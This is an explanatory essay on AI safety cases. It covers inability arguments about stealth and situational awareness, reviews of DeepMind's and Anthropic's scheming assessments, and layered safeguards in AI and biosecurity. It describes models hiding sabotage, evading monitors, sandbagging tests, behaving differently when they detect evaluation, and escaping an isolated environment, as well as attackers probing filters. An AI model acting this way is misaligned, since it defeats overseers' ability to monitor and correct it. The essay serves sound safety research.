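A company that already sells general-purpose agents may still be able to use an inability argument to show that the agents cannot do serious harm on their own initiative. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, that rests on the model lacking an ability the harm requires. The developer only has to show that the ability is missing, even if it did nothing to remove it.

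If a harm requires two abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. The developer therefore has to establish that the harm requires both abilities and that the model lacks at least one. The developer doesn't have to establish what the model's goals are, which is much harder because a model with harmful goals might behave well whenever there were signs of monitoring.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a harm requires both abilities X and Y, 80% sure that its model lacks X, and 80% sure that it lacks Y. If these judgements are independent, the developer can be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one ability and 86% sure that the whole argument holds. If the same flaw would undermine both judgements about the model, these figures fall to 80% and 72%. That leaves a 28% chance that the argument fails and the developer needs some other reason to consider the model safe. The probability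 of a catastrophe may be lower, since a model with both abilities might never use them for harm.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it had harmful goals. The argument concerns stealth and situational awareness, two abilities that Google later included in its policy on severe risks.

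Phuong and colleagues argued that a scheming model would need at least basic situational awareness, because it could not choose a workable plan without understanding how it was deployed. They cited earlier work by AI safety researchers as evidence that experts agree on this.

In their argument about stealth, Phuong and colleagues compared the model to an employee. Companies review employees' code and monitor computer systems, and the researchers argued that this default oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. If a developer oversees its model at least as closely, the model would need the stealth of a top human to do severe damage. They considered three kinds of damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people towards bad decisions.

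They then tested for both abilities. In each of five stealth tests, the model has an ordinary task and an illicit side task that it must complete without getting caught. In one, it acts as a personal assistant and must make its user miss an important meeting, then hide the evidence. In others, it must get past an automated monitor or nudge someone towards the wrong hiring decision. People tried the same kinds of task, and a model passes a test if it does better than the top half of those people.

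Each of the eleven situational awareness tests gives the model a problem it can solve only by noticing something about its own set-up. For instance, it might have to find and lift a limit on the length of its answers without anyone telling it to.

| Models | Stealth tests passed | Situational awareness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Best results, May 2025 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |

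The 2025 models, which also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed simple deceptions but did badly when they had to plan several steps. In the meeting test, they almost never deleted the evidence from the activity log, though people often remembered to. They failed many of the situational awareness tests because they didn't notice the limitation or didn't try to change the setting that caused it.

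The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Its stealth result covers four tests instead of five, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer model was worse at stealth. At that time Google had no explicit rule about which scores would be acceptable. In April 2026 Google made the pair a "tracked capability level", a category for significant risks that arise at a lower level of ability than its critical thresholds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses that model against the tracked level for loss of control.

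### What outside reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using a method for reviewing safety cases in critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter developers' bias in favour of their own case.

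The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests. But they could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a deployment decision or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which a research paper might not need to meet. The case also did not define severe harm, so they set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

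| Claim | Support in the case | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Earlier work by safety researchers | Shows that awareness matters, but not how much a model needs |
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | A comparison with employees | A plausible analogy without enough evidence |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Five tests | Moderate support within the tests, weak support for real use |
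| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven tests | Moderate support within the tests, weak support for real use |

The reviewers judged each test result by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of lacking stealth. Suppose also that a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time, but a model with stealth fails half the time, perhaps because it is bad at using the tools provided. A failure then raises the probability that the model lacks stealth from 50% to only about 66%.

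Many of the tests also overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as only about three distinct tests. They judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. In the hiring test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, which is, if anything, weak evidence against the claim. Phuong and colleagues had warned that their human comparison results were few and noisy.

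### Two disasters without stealth

The reviewers also looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused great harm without any special skill at concealment. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

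The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage qualifies. Both events were also accidents, while Phuong and colleagues wrote mainly about deliberate sabotage.

However, the main claim in their case was broader, covering any severe harm from a misaligned model, with no mention of scheming. Barrett and colleagues had asked Google DeepMind about this claim before they began, and understood that the company had made it broad on purpose. Ordinary oversight was supposed to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample, because one change got past a company's ordinary controls and caused enormous damage.

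It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about sabotage. A saboteur could have released the same update and called it a mistake, without needing exceptional stealth. But engineers make a vast number of changes, and we can't tell from the few that end in disaster how many harmful ones their colleagues catch. A saboteur might need several attempts, each with some risk of exposure. If each rejected attempt had a 20% chance of revealing the saboteur's intentions, a saboteur who needed ten attempts would have only a 13% chance of getting through the first nine unexposed. A plan that takes months, such as corrupting a research programme, also has to stay hidden for much longer than a plan to cause a sudden outage.

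Deliberate wrongdoing would be a better test. Barrett and colleagues briefly mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions. The trader needed stealth, which fits part of Phuong and colleagues' argument. The disagreement is about whether the trader needed stealth at the level of the best humans or whether the bank's controls were simply poor.

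Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply. Phuong and colleagues had already acknowledged several of the objections in their original case. They noted that AI models may act faster than people can check, that companies may oversee them less closely to save money, and that a model with superhuman coding skill might do damage its reviewers could not understand. But they did not estimate how much risk these possibilities left.

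### When the surroundings supply the missing ability

An inability argument can also fail because the model has a substitute for the missing ability. A model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions, its stored notes or the output of its tools. A model that can't conceal one large harmful action may be able to take many small steps, none of which looks suspicious. Barrett and colleagues divided the deployed system into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, but Google DeepMind had mainly tested only the language model.

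Because the other components can supply a missing ability, the reviewers recommended that developers show that both abilities are missing, instead of treating the absence of either one as sufficient. This standard is much harder to meet. In the earlier example, the developer was 80% sure that each ability was missing, so it could be only 64% sure that both were. Its confidence in the whole argument would fall from 86% to 58%.

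People can also make a missing ability unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who gives a coding agent access to important systems and a coworker who approves the agent's faulty change, which leads to a widespread outage. Stealth and situational awareness might make such an outage more likely, but the agent needs neither. A company might also run many copies of a model, each with narrow permissions, that together have almost as much access as a network administrator. If the copies could communicate, they could do things that no single copy could.

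### Product development builds the missing ability

Developers have commercial reasons to build the abilities that this safety case requires their models to lack. An agent that notices why it is stuck, finds the setting responsible and changes it can finish more work without help. It would also pass most of the eleven situational awareness tests. Planning and understanding what other people believe are also useful for ordinary work, and both contribute to stealth.

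Barrett and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem, because engineers may be undermining the safety case until the next assessment. A developer could train an agent to leave the agent's own settings alone, but the agent might still know how to change them. The developer would then be relying on the agent's good behaviour instead of its inability to change the settings.

Agents have improved a great deal since the 2025 tests. The OpenAI models that escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 overcame much greater restrictions than a limit on answer length. Phuong and colleagues tested different models, but the escape makes it harder to assume that leading models are bad at noticing and removing constraints.

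### Underperformance in tests

A failed test is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying to pass. A model might recognise that it is being tested, work out that a high score would lead to restrictions and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In the earlier example, a model with stealth failed half the time. If it deliberately failed 95% of the time, as often as a model without stealth, the result would provide no evidence about whether it had stealth.

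Sandbagging requires some of the abilities under test. The model has to recognise that it is being tested, which takes situational awareness, and may need stealth to fail convincingly. A very weak model is therefore unlikely to do it. The danger is greatest when a model has recently acquired both abilities, which is also when the developer most needs an accurate result. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that a model might sandbag, but according to Barrett and colleagues, they neither took measures against it nor explained why they could rule it out.

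*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an automated system that puts Gemini models into simulated work situations and looks for sabotage. The models misbehaved in around 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% with a more adversarial version of the system. Sometimes a model correctly identified a scenario as an evaluation, and this usually made it behave more safely. A developer therefore can't assume that behaviour in a test matches behaviour in real use, although these tests measured what the models chose to do and don't show that any model hid an ability.

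A model can also underperform unintentionally, for example when it is tested without tools. Google tries to reduce this problem by giving models extra software and computing time during evaluations. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon also covers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Deliberate underperformance can undermine a test of biological knowledge as well as a test of scheming, even though the danger in the biological case comes from a human user.

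Barrett and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, which is that the situational awareness tests record only what a model does. The tests therefore can't distinguish a model that never noticed a setting from one that noticed it and chose to leave it alone. The reviewers objected that nobody had tried to examine what was happening inside the models.

### How the argument expires

Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the models they tested, over about four months. They did not specify a measurable result that would invalidate it sooner. Barrett and colleagues want developers to define such results in advance, and to repeat the assessment after a jump in ability, a model update or a change in how the company uses the model.

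Google tries to leave a margin by setting alert thresholds below its critical levels. If a model's test score rises by five points a month and the developer repeats the full assessment every four months, the alert threshold has to be at least 20 points below the dangerous score. At ten points a month, a 20-point margin would last only two months. Google's policy lets the company test more often or move the threshold when progress speeds up.

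Developers may also miss when a model crosses an alert threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's assessment, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had become saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to show that they lacked the ability.

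### From inability to safeguards in biology

In 2025, leading developers could no longer rely on the inability argument in biology because their models might have dangerous capabilities, so they began to depend on safeguards. The argument requires a developer to show that a model lacks the ability, so it can fail well before anyone proves that the model has it.

Google reported, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. At first, Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Its policy in such cases is to apply safeguards as if the model had. Further analysis persuaded Google that the model had not reached the critical level.

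Google also changed its method to focus more directly on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold in November 2025, although it scored significantly better than its predecessor on one set of biology tests. Google still kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

The new method has a reasonable basis, since the Active Site trial also found that good answers did not necessarily lead to success in the laboratory. Google's outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save trained users time but gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. But the change shows that a developer can revise the threshold and again argue that its model lacks a necessary ability, without making the model less capable. Outsiders therefore need to know why the developer revised it.

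Google describes the information in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a high score weakens the argument that a model lacks a necessary ability but does not show that the model is dangerous. In biology, Google was arguing by late 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro could not provide enough help, but it also kept safeguards in case that judgement was wrong.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

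In 2026, limited ability was still an important part of the argument that models would not cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about this risk, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This resembles Google DeepMind's claim about stealth. Other claims are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

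Anthropic has three kinds of reason for thinking its models are safe: the models may be unable to cause a catastrophe, they may have no inclination to, and safeguards may stop them if they try. The company acknowledges that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

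Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

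The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which makes their agreement with Anthropic less reassuring. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. If the risk is low mainly because the model's abilities are limited, a more capable model will be riskier unless the company's safeguards or its evidence about the model's goals also improve.

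Google's policy already covers models too capable for the inability argument. Once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, Google can still accept the risk if safeguards reduce it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. Google DeepMind anticipated this in 2025, when it described the inability argument as an early strategy and proposed monitoring models' written reasoning once they became capable of scheming.

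### Observing an absence and maintaining it

Showing that a model lacks a pair of abilities does not prevent it from gaining the pair later. An inability argument describes the result of training so far, and further training, a new tool or a longer memory could supply what is missing. The absence can be accidental and temporary, as the bad advice in the Active Site trial was.

To keep a model from gaining an ability, a developer has to know why the model lacks it and control whatever could supply it. For example, a developer that filtered certain data out of its training set knows why the ability is missing, so it can check whether the model still lacks the ability and keep that data out of later training.

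Stealth and situational awareness are harder to keep out of a model because they develop partly from generally useful skills. But they also depend on the information and access an agent has, which a developer can partly control. The developer can leave details of its monitoring out of the agent's instructions and files, clear the agent's memory between tasks, limit its permissions and prevent copies from communicating. These restrictions make the agent less useful, and a capable enough model may still infer some of what its developer tried to hide.

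If a model unexpectedly passes a test for an ability that the developer has been trying to keep out, the developer can look for the gap in its precautions and try to close it. A developer that had only observed that the ability was missing has no such precautions to fix, so it needs other safeguards, preferably ones it has already built and tested.

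## Defence in depth and failures with a shared cause

A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability usually relies on several safeguards at once, an approach engineers call defence in depth. It might train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter both users' requests and the model's answers, and verify users' identities. An attacker gets through only if all of these safeguards fail.

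For an attack to succeed, the attacker must complete every step in the risk chain and all the safeguards must fail. These are separate conditions, and the chain shows only how hard the attack would be if nobody tried to stop it. Suppose an attacker would complete every step 20% of the time without interference, and all the safeguards fail together 1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. Either figure can be wrong if it comes from multiplying the average rates for individual steps or safeguards. An attacker who is good at one step is often good at the next, so completing the whole chain is more likely than that calculation suggests. Safeguards that fail for the same reason also protect less than their number suggests.

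### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes where it is weak, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how Reason developed the model over ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. *Human Error and Defense in Depth* presents the model as the result of a successful collaboration between a psychologist and a nuclear engineer.

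According to the Swiss cheese model, accidents in organisations result from several failures together. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors or violations by front-line workers, from latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed designs. For example, a nurse giving a patient the wrong drug is an active failure, while the hospital's earlier decision to buy two drugs in nearly identical packaging is a latent one. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in the defences open and close at random, so an organisation could have the same weaknesses for years before they happen to line up.

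Critics object that the model is too simple. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it as a chain-of-events model, along with a 1930s model that depicts an accident as a row of falling dominoes. According to *Pure reason*, an article from Safeguard, the picture is static and can't show how defences gradually erode, although Reason once added a mouse nibbling at one of the layers. Larouzee and Le Coze conclude that the model remains relevant, partly because high-risk industries have kept using it. Long use shows that people find the picture helpful, but it doesn't show that the picture prevents accidents.

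The picture also doesn't show how often the holes line up. One latent failure can open holes in several slices, even though they look independent when drawn side by side. For example, if a company cuts the team that tests its safeguards, those safeguards may all deteriorate at once.

### Three safeguards with a weakness in common

Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

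Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as a fault in a server that all three use. That fault occurs 5% of the time and disables all three, so they fail together about 5% of the time, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table shows that even a small shared cause matters.

| Share of each safeguard's failures due to the shared cause | All three fail together |
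|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.0% |
| All | 10.0% |

If half the failures are shared, adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind leaves the combined rate at 5.0%. Adding an unrelated safeguard that fails half the time cuts it to 2.5%. A poor safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than a good one if it fails for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that researchers should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same cases as the others. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

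Developers can look for shared causes by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately. If the failures were independent, the second safeguard would stop 90% of the attacks that had beaten the first. If half the failures were shared, as in the example, it would stop only about 47% of them.

### Safeguards built on similar models

Many AI safeguards are language models. According to a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, developers can prompt or fine-tune a language model to classify requests and answers. If the classifier and the model it guards learned from similar text, an unfamiliar description of a dangerous task may mislead both. Models from different companies can also share weaknesses, as the wrong advice in the Active Site trial suggests.

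Safeguards can also fail together because they all lack the same information. Refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers may each apply only to the current exchange, so someone can get past all three by dividing a project into harmless-looking parts. Building the filters on different models would not solve this.

Even a person and a classifier can share weaknesses. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code, the classifier missed roughly 116 commands. The human testers would have refused about 16 of these if their failures had been independent of the classifier's, but they refused only six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. The effect on the combined result was small, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands anyway.

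Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing AI systems so that they don't pursue harmful goals. They considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what it costs, including any loss of performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
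- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Models behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
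| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AI systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |
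| Scientist AI | A system without goals explains observations and answers questions | 1, with 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap to add to today's models, but their weaknesses overlap almost completely. All five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two. By contrast, debate and representation engineering share only one of these weaknesses, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but both are expensive. Competing companies may not pay for them, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try them.

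The counts are theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory. They don't indicate how likely each condition is, so a technique with two weaknesses could still fail more often than one with six. The analysis is also inconsistent in places. The table doesn't list deception or collusion as problems for iterated amplification, but the text mentions both as possible problems. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and access controls, so their results apply more to how developers train a model than to the filters they put around it.

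### Attackers who look for the holes

The holes in Reason's model open and close at random, but an attacker searches for them. Suppose the shared cause in the earlier example is wording that misleads all three filters, and that 5% of the wordings an attacker might try do this. An attacker who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of finding one that works. If the three filters failed independently, the chance would be 2%.

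Attackers do even better if they can tell which filter stopped them. If three independent filters each miss 10% of attempts, an attacker guessing blindly needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three. An attacker who can work on one filter at a time, keeping whatever has already worked, needs only about 30. Layers that look strong against fixed attacks can therefore be much weaker against an attacker who adapts, as the 12 published defences against prompt injection were.

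However, every attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. If each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a suspension, an attacker who needs 30 attempts has only about a 5% chance of succeeding before being suspended. Developers can also avoid revealing which safeguard blocked a request. The Frontier Model Forum describes a further proposal to covertly slow down or degrade the answers a suspicious user receives. This would make it harder for an attacker to learn from failure, but it could seriously mislead a legitimate scientist flagged by mistake.

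### Faults that go unnoticed

A company may not notice that one safeguard has failed if the others still stop most attacks. Suppose a company faces 50 attacks a year and has three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of them. It should expect one successful attack every 20 years. If one safeguard stopped working, the company should expect one every two years, so the first year might well pass without one. A company that watched only for disasters could take a long time to discover a gap like the one in Anthropic's biological classifiers, which did not cover conversations with contractors for about eleven months. Testing each safeguard with the others switched off would reveal such a fault much sooner.

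Having several safeguards can also make it easier to accept a weak one. A company that wants to stop 99% of attacks might accept a filter that misses 20% of them because a second filter misses only 5%. If every attack that beats the second filter also beats the first, 5% get through instead of the 1% expected if the filters failed independently. The combined failure rate can't exceed that of the best safeguard, so one very good safeguard limits the damage from shared causes.

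Organisations could excuse their own weaknesses in the same way, with an AI company pointing to the screening of DNA orders and a DNA company pointing to the filters on AI models. Testing this argument about incentives would take evidence of how companies set their standards. In reply to the broader worry, Dung and Mai argue that no single technique is likely to be reliable enough for catastrophic risks, so developers need several even if each is imperfect. A regulator could also require each safeguard to meet a separate standard, regardless of which other safeguards exist.

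### Safeguards outside the model

The Frontier Model Forum groups safeguards into those in the model, those in the system around it and those in wider society. If someone publishes or steals a model's weights, most of the safeguards around the model can fail at once. Controls on materials would still work, because an attacker would still need the materials.

The best-known control of this kind is DNA synthesis screening. A company that makes DNA to order can screen orders by checking that the customer is legitimate and comparing the order with a list of dangerous sequences. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that such checks are necessary but not sufficient. Under the mandatory version Guerra describes, companies would also record every order, and the same rules would apply to sales of equipment that lets customers make DNA in their own laboratories. The chief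 executives of the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026, and by September federal legislation had been proposed in the United States.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* traces several known failures of screening to the practice of comparing orders with known hazards instead of assessing what the DNA would do. Companies that use this method will tend to miss the same orders. For instance, researchers found that screening did not reliably detect some AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. They disclosed the problem privately, and revised tools did substantially better. According to the review, however, further advances in AI design will probably require stronger screening.

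DNA suppliers also can't see one another's orders, so none of them would notice if a customer split a suspicious purchase between companies. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Hopkins proposes that suppliers report possible cases to a third party, which would keep them in a database and look for patterns across companies. Suppliers couldn't see the database or their competitors' orders.

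Other proposals from 2026 cover more of the steps between an idea and an outbreak. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted agreed that layers of defence are valuable in both AI and biology, including model safeguards, access controls and synthesis screening. The priorities in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) include filters for biological design tools, enforcement of existing protections on materials and equipment, and better ways to detect outbreaks and trace their source. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also calls for investment in medical countermeasures.

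Unlike the other layers, outbreak detection and medical treatment act after a release. They reduce the harm an attack does, so an analyst can't calculate the probability of an attack by multiplying their failure rates with those of the filters. But they can lower that probability indirectly by discouraging people from trying.

### Lone attackers and states

In August 2026, RAND published a report, with Guerra as lead author, that sets out nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. The measures limit access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Deterrence works better on some attackers than others. The measures are meant for events roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, according to ScholarPeer's October article on the report, *No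 Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

RAND divided potential attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biological research is close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but it mostly won't stop a well-funded group or a state programme, so RAND would rely on deterring them. Ideologically driven groups outside government can be fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

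Guerra describes two kinds of deterrence. An attacker may hold back because investigators could trace an engineered outbreak to its source, or because a rapid medical response would make the attack largely ineffective. The second kind, called deterrence by denial, works only if governments have publicly shown that they can contain outbreaks quickly. Neither is likely to deter someone who doesn't mind being caught and believes the attack will work.

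Safeguards with no technical weakness in common can still fail together, because some attackers are better at getting past all of them. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attempts by lone attackers but 90% of attempts by state programmes, and one attempt in 100 comes from a state. Each safeguard then misses 10.8% of attempts on average. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt gets past all three, but the true figure is 0.83%, and states account for 88% of those successes. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would stop nine in ten of the remaining attempts by lone attackers but only one in ten of those by states. These rates are invented, but they show why stopping states may take a different kind of defence rather than another layer of the same kind.

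### Independence between institutions

Against any one kind of attacker, safeguards at different steps the attacker must complete should fail more independently than several filters on one model. An AI company sees conversations, a DNA company sees an order and a customer, and a health agency sees patients, so wording that misleads an AI filter doesn't change what the DNA company receives.

This independence could make up for weaker safeguards. Suppose an AI company's filter misses 10% of attackers, while DNA screening and an automated laboratory's review each miss 30%. If these failures are independent, 0.9% of attackers get past all three. By comparison, the three filters that shared half their failures let 5% through, although each missed only 10%.

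Institutions can still share weaknesses. An insider at a respected laboratory may pass identity checks at both the AI company and the DNA supplier, and may already have the equipment. If that defeated all three safeguards 2% of the time, while each one's overall failure rate stayed the same, the combined failure rate in the example would rise from 0.9% to about 2.7%. An AI system that helped someone plan a project might also help them avoid screening. Some people can skip a guarded step, so the safeguard there always fails against them. Guerra notes that some attackers can culture biological material without a commercial supplier, and that others have enough expertise to do without AI.

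National borders create another shared weakness, since an attacker may be able to use a model, a supplier and a laboratory in countries that regulate none of them. ScholarPeer reports that several of RAND's nine measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build, so the full set would not be in place until then.

RAND's analysts suggest that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies could pool their warnings to detect patterns that look like noise to each of them separately. But if every institution relied on the same database, an error or a break-in there could weaken all of them at once. They can limit that risk by using the shared warnings in addition to their own checks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes SecureDNA, a system that compares a customer's order with a database of hazards without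 revealing either. This would make some kinds of sharing less intrusive.

The main reason to expect safeguards at different institutions to fail independently is that the institutions see different things and use different methods. Researchers have tested some of the layers separately, including AI filters and DNA screening, but we lack evidence of how often safeguards at different institutions fail against the same attacker. This is especially hard to measure in biology. The Federation of American Scientists notes that uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge already make it hard to measure how much AI helps, and therefore to design safeguards that remain valid as models improve.

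An authorised team could measure some joint failures by taking a harmless project that resembles a dangerous one through an AI service, a DNA supplier and an automated laboratory. If one institution stopped the project, the team would need that institution's help to continue to the next one and learn whether the later safeguards would also have caught the attempt. The results would depend on the team's tactics, and a team of skilled professionals might reveal more about organised groups than about novices.
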